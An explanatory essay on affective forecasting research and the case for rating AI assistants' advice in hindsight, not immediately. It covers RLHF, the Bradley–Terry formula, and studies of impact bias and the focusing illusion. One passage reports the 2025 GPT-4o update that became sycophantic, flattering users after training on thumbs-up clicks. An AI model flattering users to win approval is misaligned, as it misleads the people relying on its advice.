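# Affective forecasting errors and the case for rating AI assistants in hindsight

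## Predicted feelings, immediate ratings and later judgments

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. Psychologists have studied it since about 1990, mostly by comparing how people expect an event to make them feel with how they, or others who went through the same event, report feeling afterward. Companies train and evaluate AI assistants partly on ratings that people give right after reading an answer, before they have experienced its consequences. If those ratings depend on mistaken predictions of feeling, later ratings might be a better guide to which answers help people.

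Suppose a woman in Leeds is offered a better-paid job in Bristol, and in March she asks an AI assistant whether to take it. The assistant recommends the move, citing the salary, promotion prospects and milder weather, and adds that most people settle in within a few months. She pictures herself there, expects to be much happier, and presses the thumbs-up button. In April she moves. The work is good, the evenings are lonelier than she imagined, and by summer she hardly thinks about the move. In September the company behind the assistant shows her the old conversation and asks how good the advice was.

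| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective forecast | A person's prediction of how a future event or choice will make them feel | Her expectation in March that she will be much happier in Bristol |
| Immediate approval | A rating or preference that a person gives at the end of an AI interaction, before knowing its consequences | The thumbs-up |
| Experienced affect | How the person feels when the event happens, reported in the moment or looking back | Her mood on ordinary days from April onwards |
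| Hindsight rating | A rating of the same interaction by someone who has since experienced, or seen, some of its consequences | Her answer in September |

A difference between her forecast and her experience of life in Bristol is a forecasting error. Her two ratings are both of a piece of text, and if they differ, that shows only that she changed her mind. She may have done so because the assistant misstated the rents or because September was a bad month.

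*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) draws similar distinctions in economics between predicted utility (beliefs about how an outcome will feel), decision utility (the weight an outcome carries in a choice), instant utility (the pleasure or distress of the moment) and remembered utility (the evaluation of an episode afterwards). In the paper's example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so an observer can't tell from his choices which toaster hurts. Immediate approval resembles decision utility in that it records a preference without any check on how the outcome feels. Hindsight ratings resemble remembered utility less closely, because they evaluate the advice that led to an episode rather than the episode itself.

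### Where the research came from

Earlier research on prediction dealt with external events, such as whether a share price would rise, or with people's own behaviour, such as whether they would divorce. In their review *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) argued that many such questions are indirectly about happiness, as when people want to know the share price because they think the money will make them happier. Most of the early work on feelings recorded only the forecasts, so their accuracy was unknown.

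Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell were among the first to collect both predicted and experienced feelings. In *Predicting a changing taste* (1992), they had people predict how their liking for something would change and then exposed them to it every day for a week. The items were ice cream in a pilot study, plain yogurt in the main one, and short pieces of music in both. Most often people predicted that they would like the item less, even where they came to like it more or dislike it less. Individuals' predicted changes had little or no correlation with their actual changes. Tastes were fairly stable over the week, though, so people could still have had a reasonable idea of how much they would like yogurt, even though they failed to foresee the size and direction of the change.

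Timothy Wilson, Daniel Gilbert and three co-authors studied larger events in *Immune Neglect* (1998). In its six studies, people overestimated how long they would feel bad after something unpleasant. The researchers proposed that people are mostly unaware of the mental processes that soften bad news, which the researchers called the psychological immune system.

### What a forecast can get wrong

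In their 2003 review, Wilson and Gilbert divided an affective forecast into four parts: its valence (whether the feeling will be good or bad), the specific emotion, its intensity and its duration.

People usually predict correctly whether an event will make them feel good or bad. In one experiment, students competed for a hypothetical date and won or lost at random. Every student in a separate group of forecasters expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and the winners were in a better mood than the losers on average. But the forecasters overestimated how good or bad they would feel.

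The specific emotion is also fairly easy to predict in simple cases. People who read descriptions of pictures knew that a snarling wolf would frighten them more than a kissing couple would. Emotions in social situations are harder to predict. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance described a job interview with sexually harassing questions to a group of women, who predicted that they would feel mainly anger and little fear. When the researchers put the same questions to other women who believed they were in a real interview, the main reaction was fear, and relatively few reported anger. The forecasters got the valence right, since both emotions are unpleasant, but fear and anger may lead people to act quite differently.

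People have the most trouble predicting how intense a feeling will be and how long it will last. A forecast can be wrong about how fast the feeling rises, how strong it gets or how fast it fades, and a single later measurement cannot show which. For example, college football fans overestimated how happy they would be the day after their team won. They may have expected too much joy at the final whistle, or expected the right amount but thought it would last longer. A questionnaire in September has the same limitation for the woman in Bristol.

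How much a forecasting error matters depends on the choice. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) note in *Affective Forecasting* that people know a root beer is more pleasant than a root canal. For a choice like that, they only need to predict whether each experience will be good or bad. But a choice between two tolerable places to live, such as Leeds and Bristol, depends on how much better one would be and for how long, which people predict least well.

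### How ratings become behaviour

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

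Some raters score one answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but according to Lambert the common practice is to train on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks one. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, converts these choices into scores. *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the book, sets it out. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

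P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Fitting the reward model uses the same formula to estimate the gap from raters' choices. If 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85, whatever their reasons.

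Because the reasons behind the ratings are lost, the kind of error matters more than the amount. Suppose the question about Bristol gets a cheerful answer and a more cautious one that mentions lonely evenings, and the cautious one serves users better. If some raters click carelessly, their mistakes go in both directions, so the gap between the scores shrinks, but the cautious answer stays ahead as long as most clicks are sincere. If most raters prefer the cheerful answer because they all overestimate how happy a move makes people, it gets the higher score, and more ratings only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. Training then makes cheerful answers more likely for everyone who asks something similar, including people who never rated anything.

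OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings probably had this kind of effect. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users when that was not warranted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can reward the wrong behaviour,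 but weaker evidence about forecasting, because the update combined several changes and people can enjoy flattery without predicting anything.

Two facts limit how far a rater's forecasts can spread in this way. First, RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and developers also directly reward correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, though advice about moving to Bristol can't be checked like this. Second, Lambert notes that professional workforces generate the preference data behind the most popular models. A paid rater who compares two answers about Bristol is not going to move there, so any forecast the rater makes is about somebody else's feelings.

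### The argument

The case for trusting later judgments over earlier ones is older than AI assistants. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered whether economists should value public projects by measuring people's experience, because the usual surveys of stated preferences rely on forecasts with systematic errors. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, applied similar reasoning to recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for users. They proposed showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking how well it matched their goals, and they cited evidence that many people watch more television than they endorse in retrospect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, extended the argument to RLHF. They argued that a rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the rater expects to happen next, and that the assistant's answer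 can inflate that expectation. They proposed simulated hindsight, in which evaluators see model-generated consequences of an answer before rating it.

With feelings as the thing predicted, the argument runs as follows.

1. People mispredict, in regular ways, how their choices will make them feel.
2. Immediate approval of an AI answer depends on such predictions.
3. The errors are of a kind that changes which answer or option comes first.
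4. Hindsight ratings are free of these errors, or nearly so.
5. Therefore, where the two disagree, a hindsight rating should outrank immediate approval.

Each of the four premises can be false even if the other three are true. The evidence for systematic misprediction comes mainly from work on three errors: the impact bias (overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings), the focusing illusion (giving too much weight to whatever the question draws attention to) and projection bias (expecting future tastes to be more like present ones than they will be). Even if all three are real and large, people may still choose well. Someone who expects a happiness of 9 out of 10 in Bristol and 7 in Leeds, but would actually feel 7 and 5, overestimates both by 2 points and would still be right to choose Bristol.

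Approval may also have little to do with forecasts of feeling, although forecasts do influence some decisions. In a version of the dating experiment that Wilson and Gilbert report, students imagining a loss asked for a higher dose of a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug than students who had just lost. But a user may approve of an answer because it is clear or polite, or because she believes a false statement in it. Most of the errors that Liang and colleagues studied are of this last kind. In one of their examples, a shopper hears that a television has a resolution it lacks. She knows how she would feel about the television described to her. A later rating could correct her factual mistake even if people forecast their feelings perfectly.

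*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) is a field study in which people rated a language model's answers and then reflected on them after acting. The two judgments often disagreed. Participants changed their minds especially about accuracy and relevance, and discovering factual errors would explain this at least as well as surprise at their own feelings would.

Later judgments also contain errors. Kahneman and colleagues describe colonoscopy patients who reported their discomfort every minute and afterwards rated the whole procedure. The average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted the overall rating well (a correlation of 0.67), while the length of the procedure was almost uncorrelated with it (0.03). The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reviews a study in which kidney transplant patients remembered their quality of life before the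 operation as much lower than they had reported at the time, which made the improvement look larger than it was. Wilson and Gilbert point out in the shorter review that people also come to see decisions more favourably when they cannot undo them. If the woman in Bristol has sold her flat in Leeds, she has a motive to conclude that the advice was good.

### Feeling good and valuing on reflection

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs a further assumption about what ratings are for. If the aim is for people to feel good, a better rating should remove errors about feelings. But people also choose things they do not expect to enjoy. If the woman had moved to Bristol to look after her father, she might have been sadder there every week and still judged in September that the assistant had advised her well. Or she might have been content and later thought she had wasted the year.

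Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", and they add that this does not cover all human outcomes. Preferences do not settle what counts as a good outcome either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption, common among AI researchers, that preferences adequately represent human values, partly because people construct their preferences as they go and hold values that do not reduce to one scale. That objection applies to preferences stated in hindsight as much as to earlier ones.

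Most of the psychological evidence is about feelings. In the typical study, as Wilson and Gilbert describe it, people report how happy they are "in general these days" or rate their mood against a list of emotion words. These scales are reliable enough to compare a predicted mood with a later one, but they do not measure whether people would make the same choice again or think it was worth making. Someone asked how good some advice was could answer based on their feelings or on their judgment of the choice.

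## Impact bias: overestimating how much and how long an event will matter

Early papers called the impact bias the durability bias because they dealt mainly with how long feelings last. In 1998 Gilbert and colleagues listed six possible causes. People may picture the wrong event, such as a sudden accident rather than a slow decline when they think of "going blind". They may hold false beliefs about what makes people happy, or exaggerate a bad outcome to motivate themselves. They may start from their first reaction and adjust too little for the passage of time. The other two are focalism and immune neglect, the subjects of most of the experiments.

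### How forecasts become too extreme

Focalism, which is closely related to the focusing illusion, means imagining an event without the rest of life around it. When the woman in Leeds predicts her mood in Bristol, she pictures the new job and the milder weather, because those are what she is deciding about. She doesn't picture answering emails, buying food or having a cold. Once she has moved, these things take up most of her attention, so she thinks about the move less than she expected and it affects her mood less. Focalism should therefore make people too hopeful about good events and too gloomy about bad ones.

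Immune neglect means failing to foresee one's own rationalising and coping. A rejected job applicant may decide that the interviewer was biased, or that the job was dull anyway, and feel better. Gilbert and colleagues argue that such rationalising may stop working if people notice themselves doing it. A man who has persuaded himself that he never loved his ex-wife will find this harder to believe once a friend mentions the poems he wrote her. Because people don't notice themselves coping, they leave coping out of their forecasts and expect the distress to last longer than it will. They don't make the same effort to increase their pleasure in good events, so immune neglect should distort only forecasts about bad ones.

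Gilbert and colleagues tested the idea by giving students bad news that was either easy or hard to dismiss. They told each student that an assessment had found that he or she had the worst of three personality types. Some students were told that a computer program had made the assessment, and others that a team of skilled clinicians had. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) reports that the news upset students less when it came from the computer, presumably because they could dismiss it more easily. Students who only predicted their reactions expected to be equally upset either way. Focalism can't easily explain this, because the students who received the news rated their feelings shortly afterward, when it was probably still on their minds.

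### Break-ups, tenure and elections

Three of the 1998 studies dealt with events outside the laboratory. Each asked people how happy they were in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the tenure study, the answers correlated at 0.86 with items from a longer life-satisfaction scale, which suggests that the single question was a reasonable measure.

In the break-up study, 532 students at the University of Texas described their romantic history. Those who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness of 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months. Single students also predicted how happy they would be six months into a new relationship.

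In the tenure study, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be over the ten years after getting or being refused tenure (a permanent post). Former assistant professors who had already received a decision reported how happy they were.

In the election study, voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 Texas governor's race predicted how happy they would be a month later if their candidate won and if their candidate lost. After George W. Bush won, the researchers reached 25 of those 57 voters by telephone.

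| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness | Prediction minus report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up, up to 2 months earlier | 3.89 | 5.42 | −1.53 |
| New relationship, up to 6 months | 5.79 | 5.91 | −0.12 |
| Tenure refused, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 | −1.29 |
| Tenure granted, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | +0.66 |
| Tenure refused, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 | −0.26 |
| Tenure granted, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 | −0.17 |
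| Candidate lost, 1 month | 4.07 | 5.33 | −1.26 |
| Candidate won, 1 month | 4.90 | 4.40 | +0.50 |

The large errors all concern bad events, as immune neglect would predict. Gilbert and colleagues point out that people might instead expect a loss to matter for longer because it feels bigger than the corresponding gain. But the election study contains a more direct sign of coping. Before the vote, Bush's opponents rated him 2.93 out of 7 as a likely governor and expected to give him the same rating a month after he won. A month after his win they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the rise.

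The professors' forecasts for years 6 to 10 were about right. They knew they would recover but were wrong about how soon.

These studies have weaknesses. Only seven people in the tenure study had been refused tenure within the past five years. They were about half a point less happy than those who had been granted it, but seven people are too few to show whether that difference is real. The students with recent break-ups may have included many who ended the relationship themselves, and people who have never had a break-up may be the ones who would take it hardest. The election study avoids this last problem because it compares each voter's forecast with that voter's own report, but it is very small.

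### Filling in the rest of the day

If people overestimate an event's impact because they forget the rest of their lives, reminding them of it should help. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this in *Focalism* (2000) with college football fans in Virginia. One or two months before a match between their universities, 88 students predicted how happy they would be if their team won and if it lost, both right after the match and on each of the following days. Before predicting, about half of them filled in a "diary" for a day shortly after the match. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as studying, eating and seeing friends, and then wrote down what they would be doing each hour.

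The diary made no significant difference to predictions for the day of the match. For the next three days, students who had filled it in predicted moods closer to their usual ones and expected to think about the match less. Focalism implies this pattern, since few other things occupy a fan's attention when the match ends.

The researchers measured what fans actually felt by asking 263 other students about their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays during a later season. Fans were no happier after a win than after a loss. When some of them listed what they had been thinking about that day, they mentioned the weekend's match in 3 of 283 answers.

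A third study collected both forecasts and later reports from the same 27 fans. Those without the diary expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness, on a nine-point scale, the day after a win. After their team won, they were 0.14 points below it. Fans who had filled in the diary predicted a rise of only 0.08 points and were 0.54 points below their usual level, so their error was 0.62 points, compared with 1.57 for the other group. The standard test of whether the diary reduced the error was not significant (p = 0.10), although a test of the exact pattern the researchers had predicted was. The diary group also started out happier, at 7.5 against 6.7, which left them less room to predict a rise. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a diary changes forecasts than that it makes them accurate.

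Thinking about other activities might have worked by reminding fans that they would be distracted, or by suggesting that dull work would cancel out their joy. Two further experiments by Wilson and colleagues, about hypothetical national events, supported the first explanation.

### Illness and other lasting changes

People make similar errors about serious illness as about football results. In a 2005 study, Riis and colleagues sampled the moods of haemodialysis patients and healthy people in daily life, so that the results would not depend on memory. According to the Happier Lives Institute, which researches well-being, patients averaged 0.7 and healthy people 0.8 on a scale from −2 to +2. Healthy people predicted that they would average −0.4 as patients, which is 1.1 points too low. Patients also exaggerated the difference, even though they knew what dialysis was like, and predicted a mood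 of 1.2 if they were healthy.

The institute also describes a study by Walsh and Ayton in which healthy people expected those with conditions such as diabetes or epilepsy to rate their happiness at 3.9 out of 9. The patients' average rating was 5.9. Both studies compare one group's predictions with another group's feelings, and patients who are doing badly may be less likely to take part. The study of transplant patients whose memories proved unreliable compares predictions and later ratings from the same people. Before the operation, they expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100, but a year later they rated it about 15 points higher.

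Odermatt and Stutzer (2019) used a German survey that follows the same people for many years to study those who had recently married, lost a spouse, become unemployed or become disabled. They compared how satisfied these people expected to be with their lives in five years with how satisfied they were five years later. They found systematic errors, and after marriage, widowhood and unemployment they traced these at least partly to people not foreseeing how much they would get used to the change. Because people made the forecasts after the event, they did not have to imagine its first effects, but they still misjudged what would come next.

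### When people choose what they will enjoy less

None of this shows that anyone chose badly. Gilbert and Ebert came closer to showing it by studying whether people like a choice more when they can't reverse it. They reasoned that people make the best of an outcome once they are stuck with it, but keep looking for faults while they are still deciding whether to exchange it. People who don't foresee this would want the option to change their minds even when it will leave them less satisfied.

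In the first study, the researchers taught a photography course at Harvard. Each of 64 students took twelve photographs that meant something to them and made large prints of two. The experimenter asked them to give up one print, supposedly as an example of student work for the project's headquarters in England. Half the students were told that the print would be sent straight away and that their choice was final. The others were told that they had several days to swap, and that the experimenter would phone to check before posting it.

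Some students in each group predicted how much they would prefer the print they had kept over the one they had given up in four days' time. They expected the option to swap to make no difference. The rest reported their actual preference after about three days. Students whose choice was final had come to prefer the print they kept more strongly than students who could still swap (p = 0.03). Only one student asked to swap, and the researchers left her out of the analysis. The difference was still there about a week later, when nobody could swap any more, but was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

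Students who knew that the choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which students learned whether they could exchange only after choosing. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites. Some were then told that the choice was final, and others that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students whose choice was final ranked their poster higher than before, while those who could exchange theirs did not rank it higher. Forecasters again expected no difference.

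Finally, the researchers described both versions of the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. About 66% chose the version that allowed exchanges, whose participants had ended up less pleased with their posters.

Researchers measured both the misprediction and the choice it seems to produce, which is rare, but they did so in different people. The students who stated a preference never received a poster, and nobody recorded their reasons, so they may have valued the freedom to change their minds for its own sake. Gilbert and Ebert accept that such freedom can be pleasant in itself, and useful when a mistake would be serious, as with a job or a home. The groups were also small, with 25 students reporting real preferences in the photography study, so the results need larger replications. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study with a similar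 result, in which patients with a reversible ostomy (an operation that diverts waste through an opening in the abdomen) were less satisfied with their lives than patients with a permanent one.

The photography students did not notice that the option to swap had left them worse off. When the researchers described the other group's situation and asked whether they would rather be in it, both groups gave almost the same answer, near the middle of the scale. Each student had experienced only one of the two conditions, so none could compare them. A later rating would have the same limitation if the user knows only how her chosen option turned out.

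### Do the forecast and the report answer the same question?

In most of this research, people predict how happy they will be "in general" some time after an event. Researchers later ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that many people take the first question to be about their feelings towards the event. A voter may correctly predict that she will be delighted about the new president and later correctly report that she is having an average week, but the researchers would record her prediction as an error.

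Gilbert and colleagues had already answered this objection in 1998, arguing that people who fail to realise how little they will be thinking about the event are making a real mistake, called focalism. Levine and colleagues reply that focalism requires people to have understood the question. Someone who thinks the researcher is asking how she will feel about the election, rather than about her overall mood, is not mistakenly expecting the election to dominate that mood.

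They tested this on 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the election, half the students predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. Obama's supporters predicted 7.4 and 7.5 out of 9, and McCain's supporters predicted 3.0 and 3.1.

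One to three days after the election, the researchers again assigned the two wordings at random. Students who reported their happiness in general had overestimated the effect of the result, by 0.48 standard deviations for Obama's supporters and 1.44 for McCain's (measured as Hedges's g, for which 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large). Among students who reported their feelings about the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

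Predictions also correlated far more closely with feelings about the result (0.89) than with general happiness (0.30). The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because it combines Obama's and McCain's supporters, and it was easy to predict that Obama's would be more pleased.

In another study, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the general question. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% said they thought it was about the election result.

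The researchers then tried to prevent the misunderstanding. Students in a psychology course predicted their general happiness in the week after an exam grade. Some first answered two extra questions about how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Those who answered only the usual question predicted a happiness of 4.4 out of 9 and reported 6.4. Those who answered the extra questions predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, so their error was about a third as large.

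Misunderstanding may not explain most of that improvement. When Levine and colleagues repeated the two versions with new students and asked how they had read the question, the extra questions raised the average forecast by 1.46 points. The change in how students said they had read the question accounted for only 0.14 of those points. Choosing between two readings afterwards may be a poor measure of what students had in mind, or the extra questions may have helped in another way, by making them consider how much one grade affects a whole week.

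### The meta-analysis and the reply

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. They sorted the studies by whether people reported their feelings in general or about the event, and by whether people reported them immediately or after a delay. Overestimation was large only when people reported their general feelings after a delay.

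Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argued that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, and miscoded some of them. They also objected that it averaged together conditions designed to have opposite effects, such as a standard forecast and one with a correction for bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered these criticisms in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) and quoted Wilson and Gilbert's recalculated figures.

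| What people reported | When | Overestimate in the meta-analysis (g) | Wilson and Gilbert's figure (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feelings | After a delay | 0.80 | – |
| General feelings | Immediately | 0.16 | – |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

The last two rows are based on about seven studies each, so a few coding decisions can change the answer. In one disputed study, about a spring holiday, the two sides disagreed about whether to count the holiday as a good event or a partly bad one. Levine and colleagues objected that their critics had recoded only selected studies. They also pointed out that even with the recoded figures, the error for general feelings after a delay was still significantly larger than the error for the other kinds of report.

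They also disagreed about what counts as a delay. The meta-analysis counted even two minutes or a few unrelated questions. Wilson and Gilbert found this absurd, since people must still be thinking about what has just happened. Levine and colleagues responded with an experiment. Ninety-four people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their average prediction was 4.9 out of 9. People who read the article and reported their feelings immediately averaged 4.3. Those who first answered questions about how well it was written averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. Feelings can evidently fade very fast once people turn their attention to something else. But even the immediate reports were 0.6 points below the forecasts. That gap was not significant after a correction for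 multiple comparisons, but the lack of significance doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism makes people misread the question, because those who expect an event to matter a lot can think of nothing else. Levine and colleagues found little evidence of this. Students who considered the election more important were not significantly more likely to misread the question, and the extra questions about the exam did not make students expect to think about their grade any less.

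Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate the effect of events on their general happiness. They argue that feelings about an event matter too, and that people often make choices based on them. A concert or a visit to the dentist matters mostly for how it feels at the time. Parents who have lost a child may be in their usual mood on most days and still feel intense grief whenever they think of the child, so their usual mood doesn't mean that the death hardly mattered.

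A question in September about the advice makes the woman in Bristol think about her move. She may then feel about as pleased with the move as she predicted in March, even if it makes no difference to most of her days. To find out whether she overestimated its effect on her life, the company would have to ask about her ordinary mood without mentioning Bristol, and compare her answer with a forecast from before she moved.

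### When people underestimate

People sometimes underestimate how strongly an event will make them feel. Epley and Schroeder (2014) asked some commuters in the Chicago area to talk to a stranger on the train and others to sit alone. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey, but other commuters who only imagined the two journeys predicted the reverse, partly because they underestimated how willing strangers were to talk. Someone who avoids conversation because of this mistaken belief may never find out that it is wrong.

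The meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues includes other underestimates. Two of the largest, −0.45 and −0.32, come from experiments by Andrade and Van Boven, who found that people underestimate how strongly they will react to the outcome of a gamble they turned down.

People are also likely to underestimate the effect of a problem that keeps drawing their attention. The Happier Lives Institute cites a survey in which people expected others to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia. Research on people with these conditions suggests the opposite. Someone who uses a wheelchair can spend much of the day thinking about other things, while depression affects how the whole day feels. People who have experienced neither condition may therefore worry too much about paraplegia and too little about depression.

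### How large the error is

The evidence for the impact bias is strongest for predictions of general happiness weeks, months or a few years after a bad event. In the 1998 field studies, the error was about 1.3 to 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Participants' misreading of the questions probably inflates such figures, though it is unclear from the exam study by how much. Misreading is unlikely to explain the errors in the German panel, because that survey asks about life as a whole both times and does not tie either question to an event.

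Errors about good events are less consistent. The error was zero for a new relationship, 0.7 points out of 7 for tenure, and 1.6 points out of 9 for a football win. In studies published between 2019 and 2023, people mostly overestimated unpleasant feelings, but underestimated pleasant ones about as often as they overestimated them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't imagine what an experience will be like when it changes their basic preferences, as becoming a parent can. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this with a meta-analysis of studies in which people predicted their happiness. Forecasts about life-changing events such as serious illness were about as inaccurate as forecasts about ordinary ones such as football matches. The comparison depends on how the researchers sorted the events,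 but it gives no reason to trust forecasts about ordinary events more.

Nearly all these figures are averages for a single event, and many come from American students. Few of the researchers besides Gilbert and Ebert tested whether the error changes people's choices.

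## Focusing illusion: overweighting what the question draws attention to

The impact bias makes an event seem more important than it will be. The focusing illusion can also make the wrong option look better, because it changes how much weight one attribute gets relative to the others. By Schkade and Kahneman's definition in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), people who judge a whole thing while attending to only part of it give that part too much weight.

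This definition is broad enough to include focalism, but the two can affect a choice differently. If the woman in Leeds forgets the rest of her life, the whole move seems more important to her. If she thinks mainly about the weather, she gives it more weight than rents or distance from friends, which favours the sunnier city.

### How a shift of attention can reverse a ranking

Suppose a renter has found two flats in Bristol at the same rent. One has a fine view of the harbour but is on a busy road. The other is quiet but overlooks a car park. She rates from 0 to 10 how pleasant each attribute is when she is paying attention to it, and her ratings are accurate. Suppose also that her overall happiness with a flat is the average of its two ratings, weighted by the share of her attention each attribute takes up.

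| Flat | View | Quiet | Overall when choosing (view 0.7, quiet 0.3) | Overall when living there (view 0.3, quiet 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Car park | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

When she visits the harbour flat, she notices the view first. Once she has moved in, she seldom looks out of the window, and the traffic wakes her at night. The flat leads by 1.9 points during the visit but trails by 0.9 in daily life, even though she judged the view and the noise correctly.

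If w is the weight on the view, and 1 − w the weight on quiet, the harbour flat's lead is

4w − 3(1 − w) = 7w − 3

The lead is positive when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Overweighting the view therefore reverses the ranking only if it raises w from below 3/7 to above it. If the true weight is 0.40 and she uses 0.45, she picks the wrong flat, but she loses little because the two are almost equally good at the true weight. If one flat were better on both attributes, it would rank first whatever the weights.

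Focalism alone would not reverse the ranking of the flats. If the flat takes up only a tenth of her attention on an ordinary day, it affects her mood a tenth as much as she imagined. This is true whichever flat she picks, so the quiet one is still better.

### Questions that change the weights

A single survey question can shift attention enough to change a judgment. In an experiment by Fritz Strack and colleagues, students said how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the dating question came first, the correlation between the two answers was 0.66. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated. Schkade and Kahneman report a correlation of 0.12 for that order, while *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2006) reports −0.012. The students were judging their present lives rather than making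 predictions, so the wording of a hindsight rating can create the illusion too.

Schkade and Kahneman also asked 119 students how often paraplegic people are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic person estimated that they are in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% bad and 53% good. A stranger has little to think about except the disability, while a friend also knows about the person's everyday life, such as meals and gossip. Friends might also see people at their better moments, so the comparison does not show which estimate was right.

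### Students in California and the Midwest

The main study tested the common belief that people are happier in California. Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 undergraduates, half at two Midwestern universities (Michigan and Ohio State) and half at two in Southern California (UCLA and UC Irvine). Some students rated their satisfaction with their own life overall, from −5 to +5, and then with eleven aspects of it. The rest rated how satisfied a student "with your values and interests" would be at one of the other universities.

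The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences between the regions.

| Aspect of life | Students' own satisfaction | Predictions by Midwesterners | Predictions by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
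| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. They were right that Californians liked their climate much more, but wrong to expect this to affect satisfaction with life as a whole.

The importance ratings suggest why. Students thinking about someone in the other region rated climate-related aspects of life as more important to that person's well-being (3.28 out of 5) than students thinking about someone in their own region did (3.06), a small but statistically clear difference. California's predicted advantage in overall satisfaction also disappeared once the researchers took predicted satisfaction with winter weather into account. Predicted job prospects did not account for the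 advantage in the same way. This second test is weaker than it sounds, because a student who already believes that life is better in California may rate everything about the place more highly.

Some of the errors were mistaken beliefs about how satisfied residents were, rather than mistaken weights. Students expected the Midwest to feel safer, but Californians were more satisfied with their safety. They also expected a large difference in satisfaction with cultural opportunities, and there was almost none. Someone could correct these beliefs by looking up what residents say, but would still have to decide how much the weather matters.

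One result fits the theory less well. Schkade and Kahneman told half the students that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, and this did not change the importance ratings. They concluded that people don't think about climate when judging their own lives, even after a mild reminder. But the result also suggests that mentioning an attribute isn't always enough to make people overweight it, and that comparing two places may matter more.

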